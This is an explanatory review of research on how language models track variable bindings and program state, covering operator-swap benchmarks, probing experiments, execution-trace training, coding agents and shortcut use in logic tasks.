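The benchmark changes the language in two ways. *KeywordSwap* swaps the meanings of paired operators, such as + and −, * and /, or < and >. The condition in the addition rule becomes v3 = v1 − v2, so the same line now gives −13. *KeywordObf* replaces operators and keywords with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that rarely appears in training data. If ★ stands for the letter that means plus, the line becomes `ans = (a ★ b)` and gives 33 again. Neither change affects how the program looks up a and b.

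### Results on short programs

The simplest test set contains 162 programs that the researchers adapted by hand from public coding problems, with a median length of 19 lines. These are some of the results with small-step rules:

| Model | Standard | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 25% | 5% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, written steps | 77% | 2% | 48% |
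| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

All of these except Llama are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer. Writing out its steps tripled Llama's score under the standard rules but didn't help under the swap. The other three models without such training showed the same pattern. Among the reasoning models, the ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its written reasoning) did no better under the swap, while the swap barely affected Gemini.

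*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* describes only one model as staying reliable after the rules changed. That is fair for the swap, but with unfamiliar symbols, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were also almost perfect on these short programs.

When Thimmaiah and colleagues inspected failures under the swap, the main cause was that models kept using the operators' usual meanings. One of their programs shows why this habit leaves so few correct answers. Without its declarations, which set every variable to 0, it reads roughly like this:

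```
l = 3;
r = 8;
i = l;
while (i <= r) {
    if ((i % 2) == 0) { sum = (sum + i); } else { };
    i = (i + 1);
};
```

Under the standard rules, the program adds the even numbers from 3 to 8 and ends with i = 9 and sum = 18. Under the swapped rules, `<=` means "greater than or equal to", so the loop never starts, i stays at 3 and sum stays at 0. A model that keeps the usual meanings gets l and r right and the other two variables wrong, so it receives no credit. (Descriptions of the benchmark differ on whether programs keep their text under the swap or receive new operators that preserve their behavior. If they receive new operators, the same habit makes the model answer 3 and 0 instead of 9 and 18.)

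The DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model solved 3% of the programs under the swap, but on average it got 36% of a program's variables right. Much of that 36% could come from variables such as l and r, which the swapped operators don't affect.

The models could also learn from a short solved program in the prompt, which adds 10 and 23 to get 33. Its template has a placeholder for the addition sign, so under the swap the example presumably reads `a - b` and still gives 33.

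### Tracking variables without helpful names

These programs use random strings such as `a` in place of meaningful variable names such as `maxIter`. The best models' near-perfect scores under the standard rules are therefore evidence that they can track variables without help from names, which complements the renaming experiments.

The researchers didn't remove every clue, since the program above still has a variable called `sum`. A model might also recognize a public coding problem and remember its answer, but that would only supply the 18. The model also has to report that i ends at 9, which published solutions wouldn't normally include.

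These programs also reassign variables, unlike most of the binding tasks for large models. In the example, i takes seven values in turn, and each pass through the loop must use the latest one. A model that writes out its steps can keep a record of the current values. Without written steps, the four models tested both ways solved only 24% to 33% of the programs under the standard small-step rules, so the high scores are weak evidence of what a model can track internally.

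They are also little evidence of whether a model follows the rules in its prompt. GPT-5-mini already knew how C works, so it solved every program even when the prompt contained no rules.

The swap tests whether a model follows the rules. But like the exchange of `len` and `print`, it gives a symbol a definition that conflicts with a meaning firmly learned in training, and an ordinary variable called `a` has no such meaning.

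Unfamiliar symbols have no usual meaning to conflict with the one supplied in the prompt. Todd and colleagues avoided the same conflict by training small networks on tokens without fixed meanings. With unfamiliar symbols, the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model's score rose from 3% to 77%. A model could guess the role of some symbols from their place in a line, but it would need the rules to tell most operators apart. The model must have found many definitions in the prompt, so its drop in score under the swap doesn't come from a general inability to look them up.

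Token splitting does not explain why unfamiliar symbols lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores. Rare letters can split into several tokens, so Thimmaiah and colleagues tested the model with symbols that were single tokens for it. With written steps and small-step rules, its score fell from 21.8% to 19.3%.

### Long programs and complete traces

The researchers tested the three strongest models from different families on longer programs. One set consists of 165 programs that a language model translated from C++, with a median of 106 lines. Another 165 come from a *fuzzer*, a tool that generates random programs for testing compilers, and have a median of 794 lines. These results are again for small-step rules:

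| Model | Programs | Standard | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | Translated | 82% | 4% | 63% |
| | Fuzzer | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Translated | 95% | 65% | 90% |
| | Fuzzer | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Translated | 94% | 87% | 93% |
| | Fuzzer | 69% | 39% | 47% |

Even Gemini lost 30 points to the swap on the fuzzer's programs, compared with one point on the short ones. But all three models also did much worse on the fuzzer's programs under the standard rules, so the new meanings explain only part of the difficulty. Supplying the standard rules didn't help. Gemini scored 73% without them and 69% with them.

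The fuzzer's programs test variable tracking well because their variable names are random letters and their calculations have no recognizable purpose. Under the standard rules, Gemini got 95% of the variables right on average. This figure somewhat overstates its tracking ability, because the fuzzer gives every loop its own counter, which keeps its starting value if the program never reaches that loop. In one 492-line program that Gemini solved, 39 of the 47 variables were such counters.

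Thimmaiah and colleagues also looked for program features that predict failure. The number of assignments executed was among the strongest predictors on the fuzzer's programs when the prompt contained no rules. Going from the lower to the upper quartile of this number cut the estimated odds of success by 12% to 33%, depending on the model. Programs with more assignments also tend to be more complex in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the models fail because they don't keep values up to date.

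The hardest task asks for a complete trace, which lists every rule in the order it applies and the value of every variable after each step. The best score was 35%, even though the task used only the short human-written programs. Gemini reached that score with both the swapped rules and the unfamiliar symbols, and scored 32% with the standard rules, so learned meanings do not explain its difficulty with traces. These traces have a median of 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 95% of the time would complete only 36% of 20-step traces.

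### Predicting whether a program runs

Long traces leave many opportunities for error, so some of the same researchers designed a task with a much shorter answer. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked models whether a program runs successfully and, if not, which rule it violates. They took 491 working programs from the benchmark and made five faulty versions of each:

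- a `break` outside a loop
- a `continue` outside a loop
- a division by zero
- a remainder (`%`) with a divisor of zero
- a variable that the program never declared

Random guessing scored 16% to 18%. These are the small-step results for the three models that did best on short programs, all of them open models:

| Model | Programs | Standard | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
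| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | Human-written | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| | Fuzzer | 90% | 57% | 57% |
| Ministral 3 14B, written steps | Human-written | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| | Fuzzer | 76% | 51% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, written steps | Human-written | 97% | 78% | 68% |
| | Fuzzer | 77% | 44% | 29% |

The DeepSeek-distilled model scored 71% under the swap, compared with 3% on final values, but most of this task doesn't depend on the swapped operators. Of the five faults, only division by zero involves one, since `%`, `break`, `continue` and declarations keep their usual meanings. Under the swap, `*` stands for division, so the faulty line might read `a = (3045 * 0)`. A model that treats this as multiplication misses the fault and reports that the program runs.

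Working programs and each of the five kinds of fault make up a sixth of the examples, so a model that missed every division by zero and made no other mistake would score 83%. No model exceeded 81% under the swap on the short programs, with either notation. Marinov and colleagues also found that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap. The models may therefore be failing almost completely on the one fault that tests the new meanings, even though the overall loss looks moderate.

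Across all the models tested, unfamiliar symbols lowered accuracy on short programs by a median of 32 points, compared with 19 for the swap. The earlier benchmark showed the opposite order, but its tasks were also different. Unfamiliar symbols make `break` and `continue` unrecognizable, and two of the five faults depend on them. Accuracy fell most on those two faults, while models recognized undeclared variables and arithmetic errors more reliably. On the fuzzer's programs, however, undeclared variables were among the faults that models missed most often.

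Some of the errors are clerical. In a five-line program, the DeepSeek-distilled model correctly identified the fault as a remainder with a divisor of zero, but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. This is scored as a failure, and one such slip anywhere in a complete trace would make the whole trace count as wrong.

### Inability, habit or accumulated slips?

The results on short programs suggest that language models can follow supplied rules. Gemini followed the swapped rules almost perfectly. QwQ 32B solved 7% of the programs with swapped small-step rules, but 71% when the same rules were in K notation.

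The notation may matter because small-step rules put ordinary arithmetic signs next to program signs that now mean something else. Under the swapped rule for +, for example, the program's v1 + v2 gives v3 if v3 = v1 − v2. K uses `-Int` for built-in subtraction, which makes it easier to tell apart from the program's own operators. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because o3-mini did better with small-step rules (63%) than with K (41%).

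A task about single statements also suggests that using a symbol's familiar meaning is a habit models can sometimes override. The prompt gives the current values of the variables, and the model lists the rules needed to execute the statement. With small-step rules, the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model fell from 47% to 38% under the swap, while GPT-5-mini went from 80% to 81%. These changes are small compared with those in the models' final-value results. But a model can often find the right rule by matching the operator in the statement to the same operator in a rule, without using the operator's new meaning, so it may still calculate with the old one.

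On long programs, occasional slips probably matter more, because a model that usually applies the swap can get the final value wrong by missing it once. The median fuzzer program carries out 86 assignments, so one slip in about every 150 assignments would be enough to cause Gemini's entire fall from 69% to 39%.

Accuracy depends on more than the number of steps, however. GPT-5-mini solved 79% of the short programs under the swap, and their median trace has 20 steps. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, the model would solve about 12% of programs with 180 steps, the median for the translated programs, and 11% of those with 190, the median for the fuzzer's programs. It actually solved 65% of the translated programs and 17% of the fuzzer's. The fuzzer's programs must therefore be harder than the translated ones for other reasons. They have over seven times as many lines,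 deeper nesting and longer expressions.

Newer models have since superseded GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest in the original benchmark. The low scores show how strong the habit was in many models of 2024 and 2025, but Gemini's scores on short programs show that a language model can avoid it.

As with renamed variables, wrong answers could reveal why a model failed better than scores can. A researcher could run each program under both the usual and the swapped meanings. If a model's wrong answer gives every variable the value it would have under the usual meanings, the model never adopted the new rules. If the answer matches neither result, the model may have followed the new rules for most of the program and lapsed once, or made an arithmetic mistake.

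## Do models track program state internally or in the text they write?

Besides looking variables up internally or guessing from statistical regularities, a language model can write intermediate values into its own text and read them back. Take a 4-hop query:

```
a=7
d=3
b=a
c=b
e=d
f=c
#f
```

A *forward pass* is one run through all the network's layers, and it produces one token. If the model has to answer immediately, a single pass must get from f to c, from c to b, from b to a, and from a to 7. If the model may write first, it can spread the hops over four passes:

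| Pass | Last token so far | Line the model needs | Token it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f=c | c |
| 2 | c | c=b | b |
| 3 | b | b=a | a |
| 4 | a | a=7 | 7 |

Each pass needs only one lookup, and the next pass starts again from the first layer. A longer chain takes more tokens instead of more layers, so the depth limits on a single pass no longer apply.

Following names backward can still give the wrong value for j when a program reassigns a variable, as in k=2, j=k, k=9. The model can avoid the mistake by going through the program in order and writing down every variable's value after each line:

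```
k=2     k:2
j=k     k:2  j:2
k=9     k:9  j:2
```

The latest written record always holds the current values, so the model never has to work out which assignment to k applies. This shortens the lookup, but the model still has to find the right entry in the record and carry out each line correctly. Written steps don't help a model that misreads every line, as many models did when their prompts swapped the meanings of operators.

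### Probing for unwritten states

A model wouldn't need written steps if it kept the program's state up to date in its activations. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for such a state in a 350-million-parameter Transformer. They trained it from scratch on programs that steer a robot around a grid with five operations: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick one up. Before each program, the training text shows five starting grids and the grids the program turns them into, but never the grids in between.

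By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new examples were correct. Jin and Rinard trained probes on its activations to predict three features after each operation: the robot's position, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. Averaged over the three features, a linear probe scored 63.2% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1%.

These scores alone don't show that the model tracks the robot, because its activations might contain only the starting grid and a list of operations, and the probe might learn to run the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the operations new meanings, ran the same programs again, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. If the activations contained only a list, the new meanings should be as easy for a probe to learn as the old ones.

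| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five operations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings gave the best score every time, which suggests that the activations contain something about the robot's actual state. The size of the effect is harder to judge. Under the original meanings, the two marker operations don't affect the robot's position or direction, but after the full reassignment every operation moves or turns it, so the new states may be harder to compute. Exchanging left and right keeps the difficulty about the same, and the gap there is only 2 to 6 points. But a probe could partly convert the actual state into its mirror image, which would make that gap smaller than the real effect. Jin and Rinard also didn't intervene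 on the activations, so they don't show that the model uses the state when it writes programs.

### Tracking without going line by line

The Python line `a, b, c = b, c, a` reassigns three variables at once, and a series of such lines shuffles their values repeatedly. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on this problem without the Python syntax. The models read up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and had to give the order after each one.

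To see how the models tracked the order, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle, which changed the answer. They then restored the original activations over longer and longer stretches of the sequence, one layer at a time. The results matched the pairwise grouping that Liu and colleagues had described for automata, which needs only seven rounds for 100 shuffles. Probes also supported this explanation, because deeper layers held the correct order for exponentially longer sequences. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model simulated the shuffles one by one.

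Some models combined this method with a heuristic. They first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used grouping to find the right one. These models generally did worse than the others on longer sequences. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned.

A Transformer can track changing values internally without keeping a table that it updates line by line. In the middle layers, a position holds the combined effect of a block of shuffles, which doesn't depend on the order before that block. A probe for the current order would fail there, even though the model is partway through computing it.

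During training, these models saw the correct order after every shuffle, information that ordinary code doesn't provide. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the problem into code that revealed values through print statements. Transformers still failed at it, while some linear recurrent networks did very well.

### Recognizing what a variable does

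*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* looks for internal tracking of real code in five language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. It studies a variable's *role*, or how its value behaves over time. For example, a "gatherer" accumulates contributions, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. The researchers used program analysis to label eleven roles in 126,926 files across five programming languages, and trained linear probes to recognize them from the residual stream.

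They then tested the probes on 1,698 edits that removed a variable's role. For instance, deleting the condition in `if x < low: low = x` would make `low` hold the latest value instead of the lowest. The probes usually scored the old role higher on the original code than on the edited code, with a paired accuracy of 0.813 to 0.877 depending on the model. A classifier that used only short character sequences from the code reached 0.750, so surface features explain much of this success. Variable names explain little of it, since replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered a similar ranking measure by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

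But when the probes classified whether a variable had the role, they still assigned the old role in 68% to 71% of the edited cases. Both results are possible because the edit can lower a score without bringing it below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5 and the score drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the probe ranks the pair correctly but still misclassifies the edited version.

Steering gave weaker results. The researchers removed directions associated with particular roles from three Gemma models. This made the role disappear from 41 of 91, 72 of 109 and 131 of 187 programs, but only 2, 4 and 15 of the programs without the role passed their tests. Removing random directions produced about as many such passing programs. The interventions may simply have made the models worse at writing code.

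Even a perfect probe for variable roles would not show whether a model tracks program state internally, because a model can represent that `low` holds a minimum without representing that its current value is 4.

### Do models use the values they write?

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. Without written steps, the model began to struggle when both factors had three digits, and it failed completely on larger numbers. With written steps, it was almost always right. Removing words such as "carry" from the steps made little difference as long as the numbers stayed.

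To test whether the model used these numbers, the researchers changed one of them, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. For 8493 × 7, the model begins with 3 × 7 = 21 and writes the digit 1 and the carry 2. The next step is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, and the product is 59,451. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the next step became 67 and the model gave 59,471. It used the false carry even though the 21 was still in the text. The test resembles an interchange intervention, but it is easier to interpret because researchers don't have to search the activations for the value.

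In multiplication, the change had the predicted effect in 7,383 of 9,999 cases. About half of the failures (1,291) came from shortcuts. In one case, the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000 and the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still wrote the correct product, apparently because it had learned to copy any number multiplied by 1. The model therefore does not always use the values it writes in its steps.

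Zhu and colleagues also tested how much the model can compute between one written value and the next. In the grid task, they replaced each number in the steps with a single special token, then merged neighboring tokens so that 9 tokens replaced 25. This required the model to do up to three comparisons and additions per token. Accuracy barely changed for values of one or two digits but fell to almost zero for larger values.

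The study covers one small model that learned to write out fixed procedures. Larger models that reason in their own words may rely less consistently on what they write.

### Training on execution traces

Meta's Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters, learned to write program states from real executions. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables after each line. In simplified form, a record looks like this:

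```
x = 4        {"x": 4}
y = x + 1    {"x": "..", "y": 5}
x = x + y    {"x": 9, "y": ".."}
```

Two dots mean a value hasn't changed. This saves tokens but makes the lookup longer. To carry out the third line, the model finds y in the state just above but has to go back one more state for x. In a long program, the last written value of a variable may be hundreds of lines back. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) cites experiments by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues in which models predicted outputs more accurately when they kept updating a single, self-contained record.

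Meta's team compared several ways of answering on CRUXEval, a benchmark that asks for the outputs of short Python functions:

| What the model writes | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Only the output | 66.6% |
| Only the output, in the trace format | 58.1% |
| The state after every line | 87.7% |
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% |

So the model could work out many short functions without writing anything down, but writing out states or reasoning eliminated most of the remaining errors. The reasoning averaged 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for the traces. About 97% of the states in the traces were exactly right.

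*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested the same model on much longer traces, using programs that shuffle the values of five variables up to 128 times. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, although the model wrote out the state after every line. Most failures began when it copied the next line of the program incorrectly, such as `a, b, c = c, a, b` instead of `a, b, c = b, a, c`. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, the model got 90% of the 128-line programs right, which is about one mistake in every 1,200 updates if mistakes were independent and never canceled out. The model therefore had more trouble finding its place in the program than updating the values.

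Text strings caused a different problem. The model made no mistakes on Rahmani's programs that applied five functions in a row to numbers, lists and other non-string data, although there were only ten programs for each type. On strings it was right 25% of the time. One likely reason is that the tokenizer can split the same characters differently after each change, so the text the model needs to find no longer appears as the same tokens.

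### Newer models with and without reasoning

Few models train on traces as heavily as Meta's, but many now write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) measured what this reasoning adds when a model can't run code. They built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contest problems. For each case, a model had to predict the program's output on two inputs, one of which made the program run longer. For the longer run, it also had to give the values of several variables at a chosen point inside a loop and again just after the loop.

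| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| gpt-5.6-sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Across all four tasks, gpt-5.6-sol scored 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimal reasoning. The 25.2% may overstate what the model can do in a single forward pass, because the minimal setting may allow a little reasoning and an answer can take several tokens.

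A model can sometimes predict a program's output without tracking every variable. In one of the programs, a loop runs 1,002 times over a string of alternating zeros and ones, so a model could calculate the final total from a pattern. Such patterns may explain why the models did better on the final output than on the variables' values after the loop. The questions about values were also stricter, since every value had to be right.

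Longer runs made the task harder overall. In 2,397 comparisons on identical Python code, switching from the short run to the long one turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. But Chen and colleagues caution that the inputs also differed in other ways, such as which program branches they triggered.

### What running the code adds

A coding agent is a language model that can repeatedly read files, edit them and run programs. If it needs the value of w, it can add `print(w)`, run the program and read the result. The Python interpreter follows the chain of references, so the model only has to copy a number from the output.

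Agents often inspect values this way. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how six models tackled SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. In the test files that the agents wrote, statements that print a value outnumbered statements that check a condition. However, writing test files didn't seem to make much difference to success. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% of the tasks and solved 74.4% of the issues, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

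Running code may not explain most of the agents' success either. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in public records that agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. They then gave two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, 200 issues and told them not to run the projects' code. This lowered the success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, well within what chance could produce. In a stricter experiment that blocked the commands for running tests, Claude Code solved 63 of 100 issues, compared with 67 when it could run anything. With samples this small, the true loss could still be several points.

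Test results can help more when an agent has several solutions to choose from. Meta's model solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. Submitting the most common of several solutions raised this to 58.4%, and using test results to choose among 16 raised it to 65.8%.

Even without running code, the agents in the experiment by Lin and colleagues used many forward passes. Claude Code produced about 16,000 tokens per issue and Codex about 95,000, and each token could record something for later passes to use. The agents could also search the project and reread the relevant lines whenever they needed them. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how many references a model can follow internally.

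Fixing a bug may also require less tracking of values than one would expect. Meta's team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter versions of its model on different mixtures of data. Adding execution traces raised accuracy on predicting outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the model solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified issues with the traces (18.4%) as without them (18.6%).

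## On logic tasks, do Transformers deduce or exploit statistical features?

Some logic problems need variable binding more than others. A *propositional* problem consists of whole statements that are true or false:

```
If it rains, the road is wet.
If the road is wet, the road is slippery.
It rains.
Is the road slippery?
```

This takes retrieval and chaining, much like a 2-hop query. The solver finds the rule that ends in "slippery", sees that it depends on "wet", and traces "wet" back to the rain. A *quantified* problem adds a placeholder:

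```
For every x, if x is a raven and x is old, then x is black.
Rex is a raven.
Otto is old.
Is Rex black?
```

The premises don't settle the question, because x must stand for the same bird throughout the rule and we don't know that Rex is old. A solver that only checked whether both conditions appear somewhere among the facts would wrongly answer yes. If every problem mentioned only one bird, the test would never reveal this flaw.

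### Quantified logic in nonsense words

Reasoning models from 2025 already solved such problems almost perfectly, even when the words meant nothing. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, generated problems from formulas with at most two variables and put each one into both English and the vocabulary of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". "A human chased a donkey that chased it" became "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it". Both sentences have the form

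∃x ∃y (Nx ∧ My ∧ Rxy ∧ Ryx),

which means that there are an x and a y such that x is N, y is M, and each does R to the other.

The benchmark has three tasks. Models translate sentences into formulas, pick which of six conclusions follows from some premises, and build *countermodels*, small imaginary worlds that show an argument is invalid. For example, the argument "every F is G, and a is G, so a is F" has a countermodel with two individuals, 0 and 1, where 0 is both F and G, 1 is only G, and a names 1.

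Averaged over ten models, accuracy at picking conclusions was 83.0% in English and 84.4% in nonsense words. Translation accuracy was 70.7% in English and 69.2% in nonsense words. OpenAI's o3 scored between 95% and 99% on all three tasks. Scores for models without special training in reasoning varied much more across tasks. GPT-4o picked the right conclusion 86.3% of the time but built a correct countermodel only 10.0% of the time.

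Rabern and colleagues suggest that models like GPT-4o may judge arguments without using logicians' procedures. That is possible, but giving a countermodel is also harder than showing that a conclusion follows, because a countermodel has to satisfy every premise at once, while one chain of steps is enough to show that a conclusion follows. Most of the failed countermodels were well-formed, and they typically failed because a premise came out false.

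A training experiment gives better evidence that translating sentences into logic and drawing inferences are separate skills. After training on 200,000 translations and countermodels, a small Llama model translated 95.7% of sentences correctly, up from 8.3%. But learning to write formulas with correctly bound variables did not make it better at picking conclusions. Many of its responses no longer chose a conclusion, and among those that did, accuracy was 35.0%, compared with 37.7% before training.

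Replacing English words with nonsense words is a kind of consistent renaming. It removes any clues in the words' meanings but preserves the number of premises and their length and form, which can also be clues.

### One set of problems, sampled in two ways

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed how badly such clues can mislead a network. The experiment is now dated because it used BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018. The problems use propositional logic and concern one person, Alice. Each lists some adjectives that are true of her and some rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and asks whether another adjective follows. A problem involves 5 to 30 adjectives and takes up to six steps to solve.

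BERT can represent a correct solution. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer parses the problem and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions already hold. This version solved every problem that required up to ten reasoning steps.

They then trained BERT on problems generated in two ways. In *rule-priority* sampling, the generator picks facts and rules at random and computes what follows. In *label-priority* sampling, it randomly assigns true or false to each adjective, then picks facts and rules consistent with those values. Either method can produce any problem in the set. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

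| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The rules of logic are the same in both samples, so a network that had learned them should do about equally well on each. A network trained on both samples together scored near-perfectly on both. But when the researchers changed the label-priority generator slightly, so that true statements had more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

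Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This seems too strong for the network trained on rule-priority problems. It solved 99.3% of the two-step label-priority problems, so it may have chained rules for a few steps and relied on statistical features beyond that. The network trained on label-priority problems was close to guessing after only two steps.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

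One of these features is the number of rules in a problem. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements. Among rule-priority problems, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

This correlation follows from logic itself, so it will appear in any sample not specially constructed to avoid it. But its strength varies between samples, so a network that relies on it will make mistakes when the sampling changes. More facts also make "true" more likely, while rules with more conditions make it less likely.

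Researchers can remove one feature by discarding problems until "true" and "false" are equally common at each of its values. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some value are true, and p is above one half. Only a share 1 − p are false, so a balanced set can keep 2(1 − p) of the problems. To end up with as many as before, the generator has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. The cost rises quickly when features combine:

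| Problems with | Share that are true | Times as many problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| and an average rule length of about 2.7 | 97.5% | 20 |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 56 |

Statistical features can combine in too many ways to list, and removing one may strengthen another. In Wu and colleagues' programs, the sampling that stopped the longest-chain rule from working made the first-line rule useful.

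Zhang and colleagues balanced only the number of rules, and only up to 80, which took 5.6 million problems. A network trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original network. The original network's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when they tested it on the balanced set. They attribute the whole drop to the network counting rules, but the balanced problems also seem slightly harder, since even the network trained on them scored 94.4% on the balanced problems and 97.0% on the unbalanced ones.

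Another remedy is to require more than a yes-or-no answer. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) adds proof steps to the same problems, so that a network has to identify the next rule to apply, which it can't infer from the number of rules.

### Climbing a tree backward

A network trained on this kind of task can learn to chain implications. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through 16-node trees. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the network writes the path from the root to the goal. If each edge from A to B means "if A then B", the path is a proof of the goal. The network found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

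At a fork, the network has to know which branch leads to the goal before it writes the next node. Working backward from the goal avoids any search, because every node has only one parent:

1. In layer 1, the end of each edge receives a copy of the edge's start, so the position of B also carries A. The last position receives a copy of the goal.
2. In each later layer, a *deduction head* looks for the edge that ends at the current node and copies its start. This moves one step up the tree.

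Five layers can therefore climb five edges. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues used *causal scrubbing*, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is right. For example, if the head in layer 3 contributes only the node two edges above the goal, then replacing its output with its output from any other tree that has the same node in that position shouldn't affect performance. Such swaps preserved nearly all of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges.

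For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them at the last position. Replacing the stored paths with those from another tree barely affected performance on paths of up to five edges but hurt it considerably on longer ones.

The network also has a statistical shortcut to fall back on. Its last two layers favor children of the current node that have children of their own, since an unfinished path usually has to continue. This helps most when the network has too few layers to finish chaining. The network therefore deduces up to a certain depth and relies on the shortcut beyond it.

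The task was easier than a program in one respect, because each node had one token for the start of an edge and a different token for the end. The researchers also analyzed only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root.

### Finding rules and facts in pretrained models

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, looked for deduction in models that had not trained specially for it. Their prompts contain a few solved examples and then a problem like this:

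```
If A or B, then C. If D, then E.
A is true. D is true. B is false.
Is C true or false?
```

The model answers with a short proof that begins "A is true". Its first word already requires finding the right rule and then the right fact, so the researchers studied how the model chooses it. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, got about 83% of these proofs right. It used four groups of attention heads in sequence:

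1. At the C in the question, *rule-locating* heads attend to the rule that ends in C. One of them puts over 85% of its attention on that rule's conclusion.
2. *Mover* heads carry the information to the end of the prompt.
3. *Fact-processing* heads attend to the relevant fact, "A is true".
4. *Decision* heads attend to the A itself, which becomes the answer.

These four groups contain only 13 heads. With all the other heads frozen at their values from a prompt that asked about E, the model kept 94% of its preference for the right word. Leaving out any one group reduced this to 17% or less, and usually reversed the preference.

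To check the first step, they wrote a second prompt with the two rules in reverse order, which doesn't change the answer. They then copied only the keys at the rules' positions from this prompt into the original. Heads use keys to locate tokens, so a head matching on C should now attend to the wrong rule. As expected, the keys with the largest effects belonged to the rule-locating heads.

Hong and colleagues call the models' reasoning "lazy" because most of the circuit's computation happens after the question. But their main intervention changed only the question, which can't affect earlier positions, so it could not have revealed any preparatory computation over the rules and facts. Their comparison with three-layer networks trained on the same task, whose second layer already held a readable partial answer, is more convincing.

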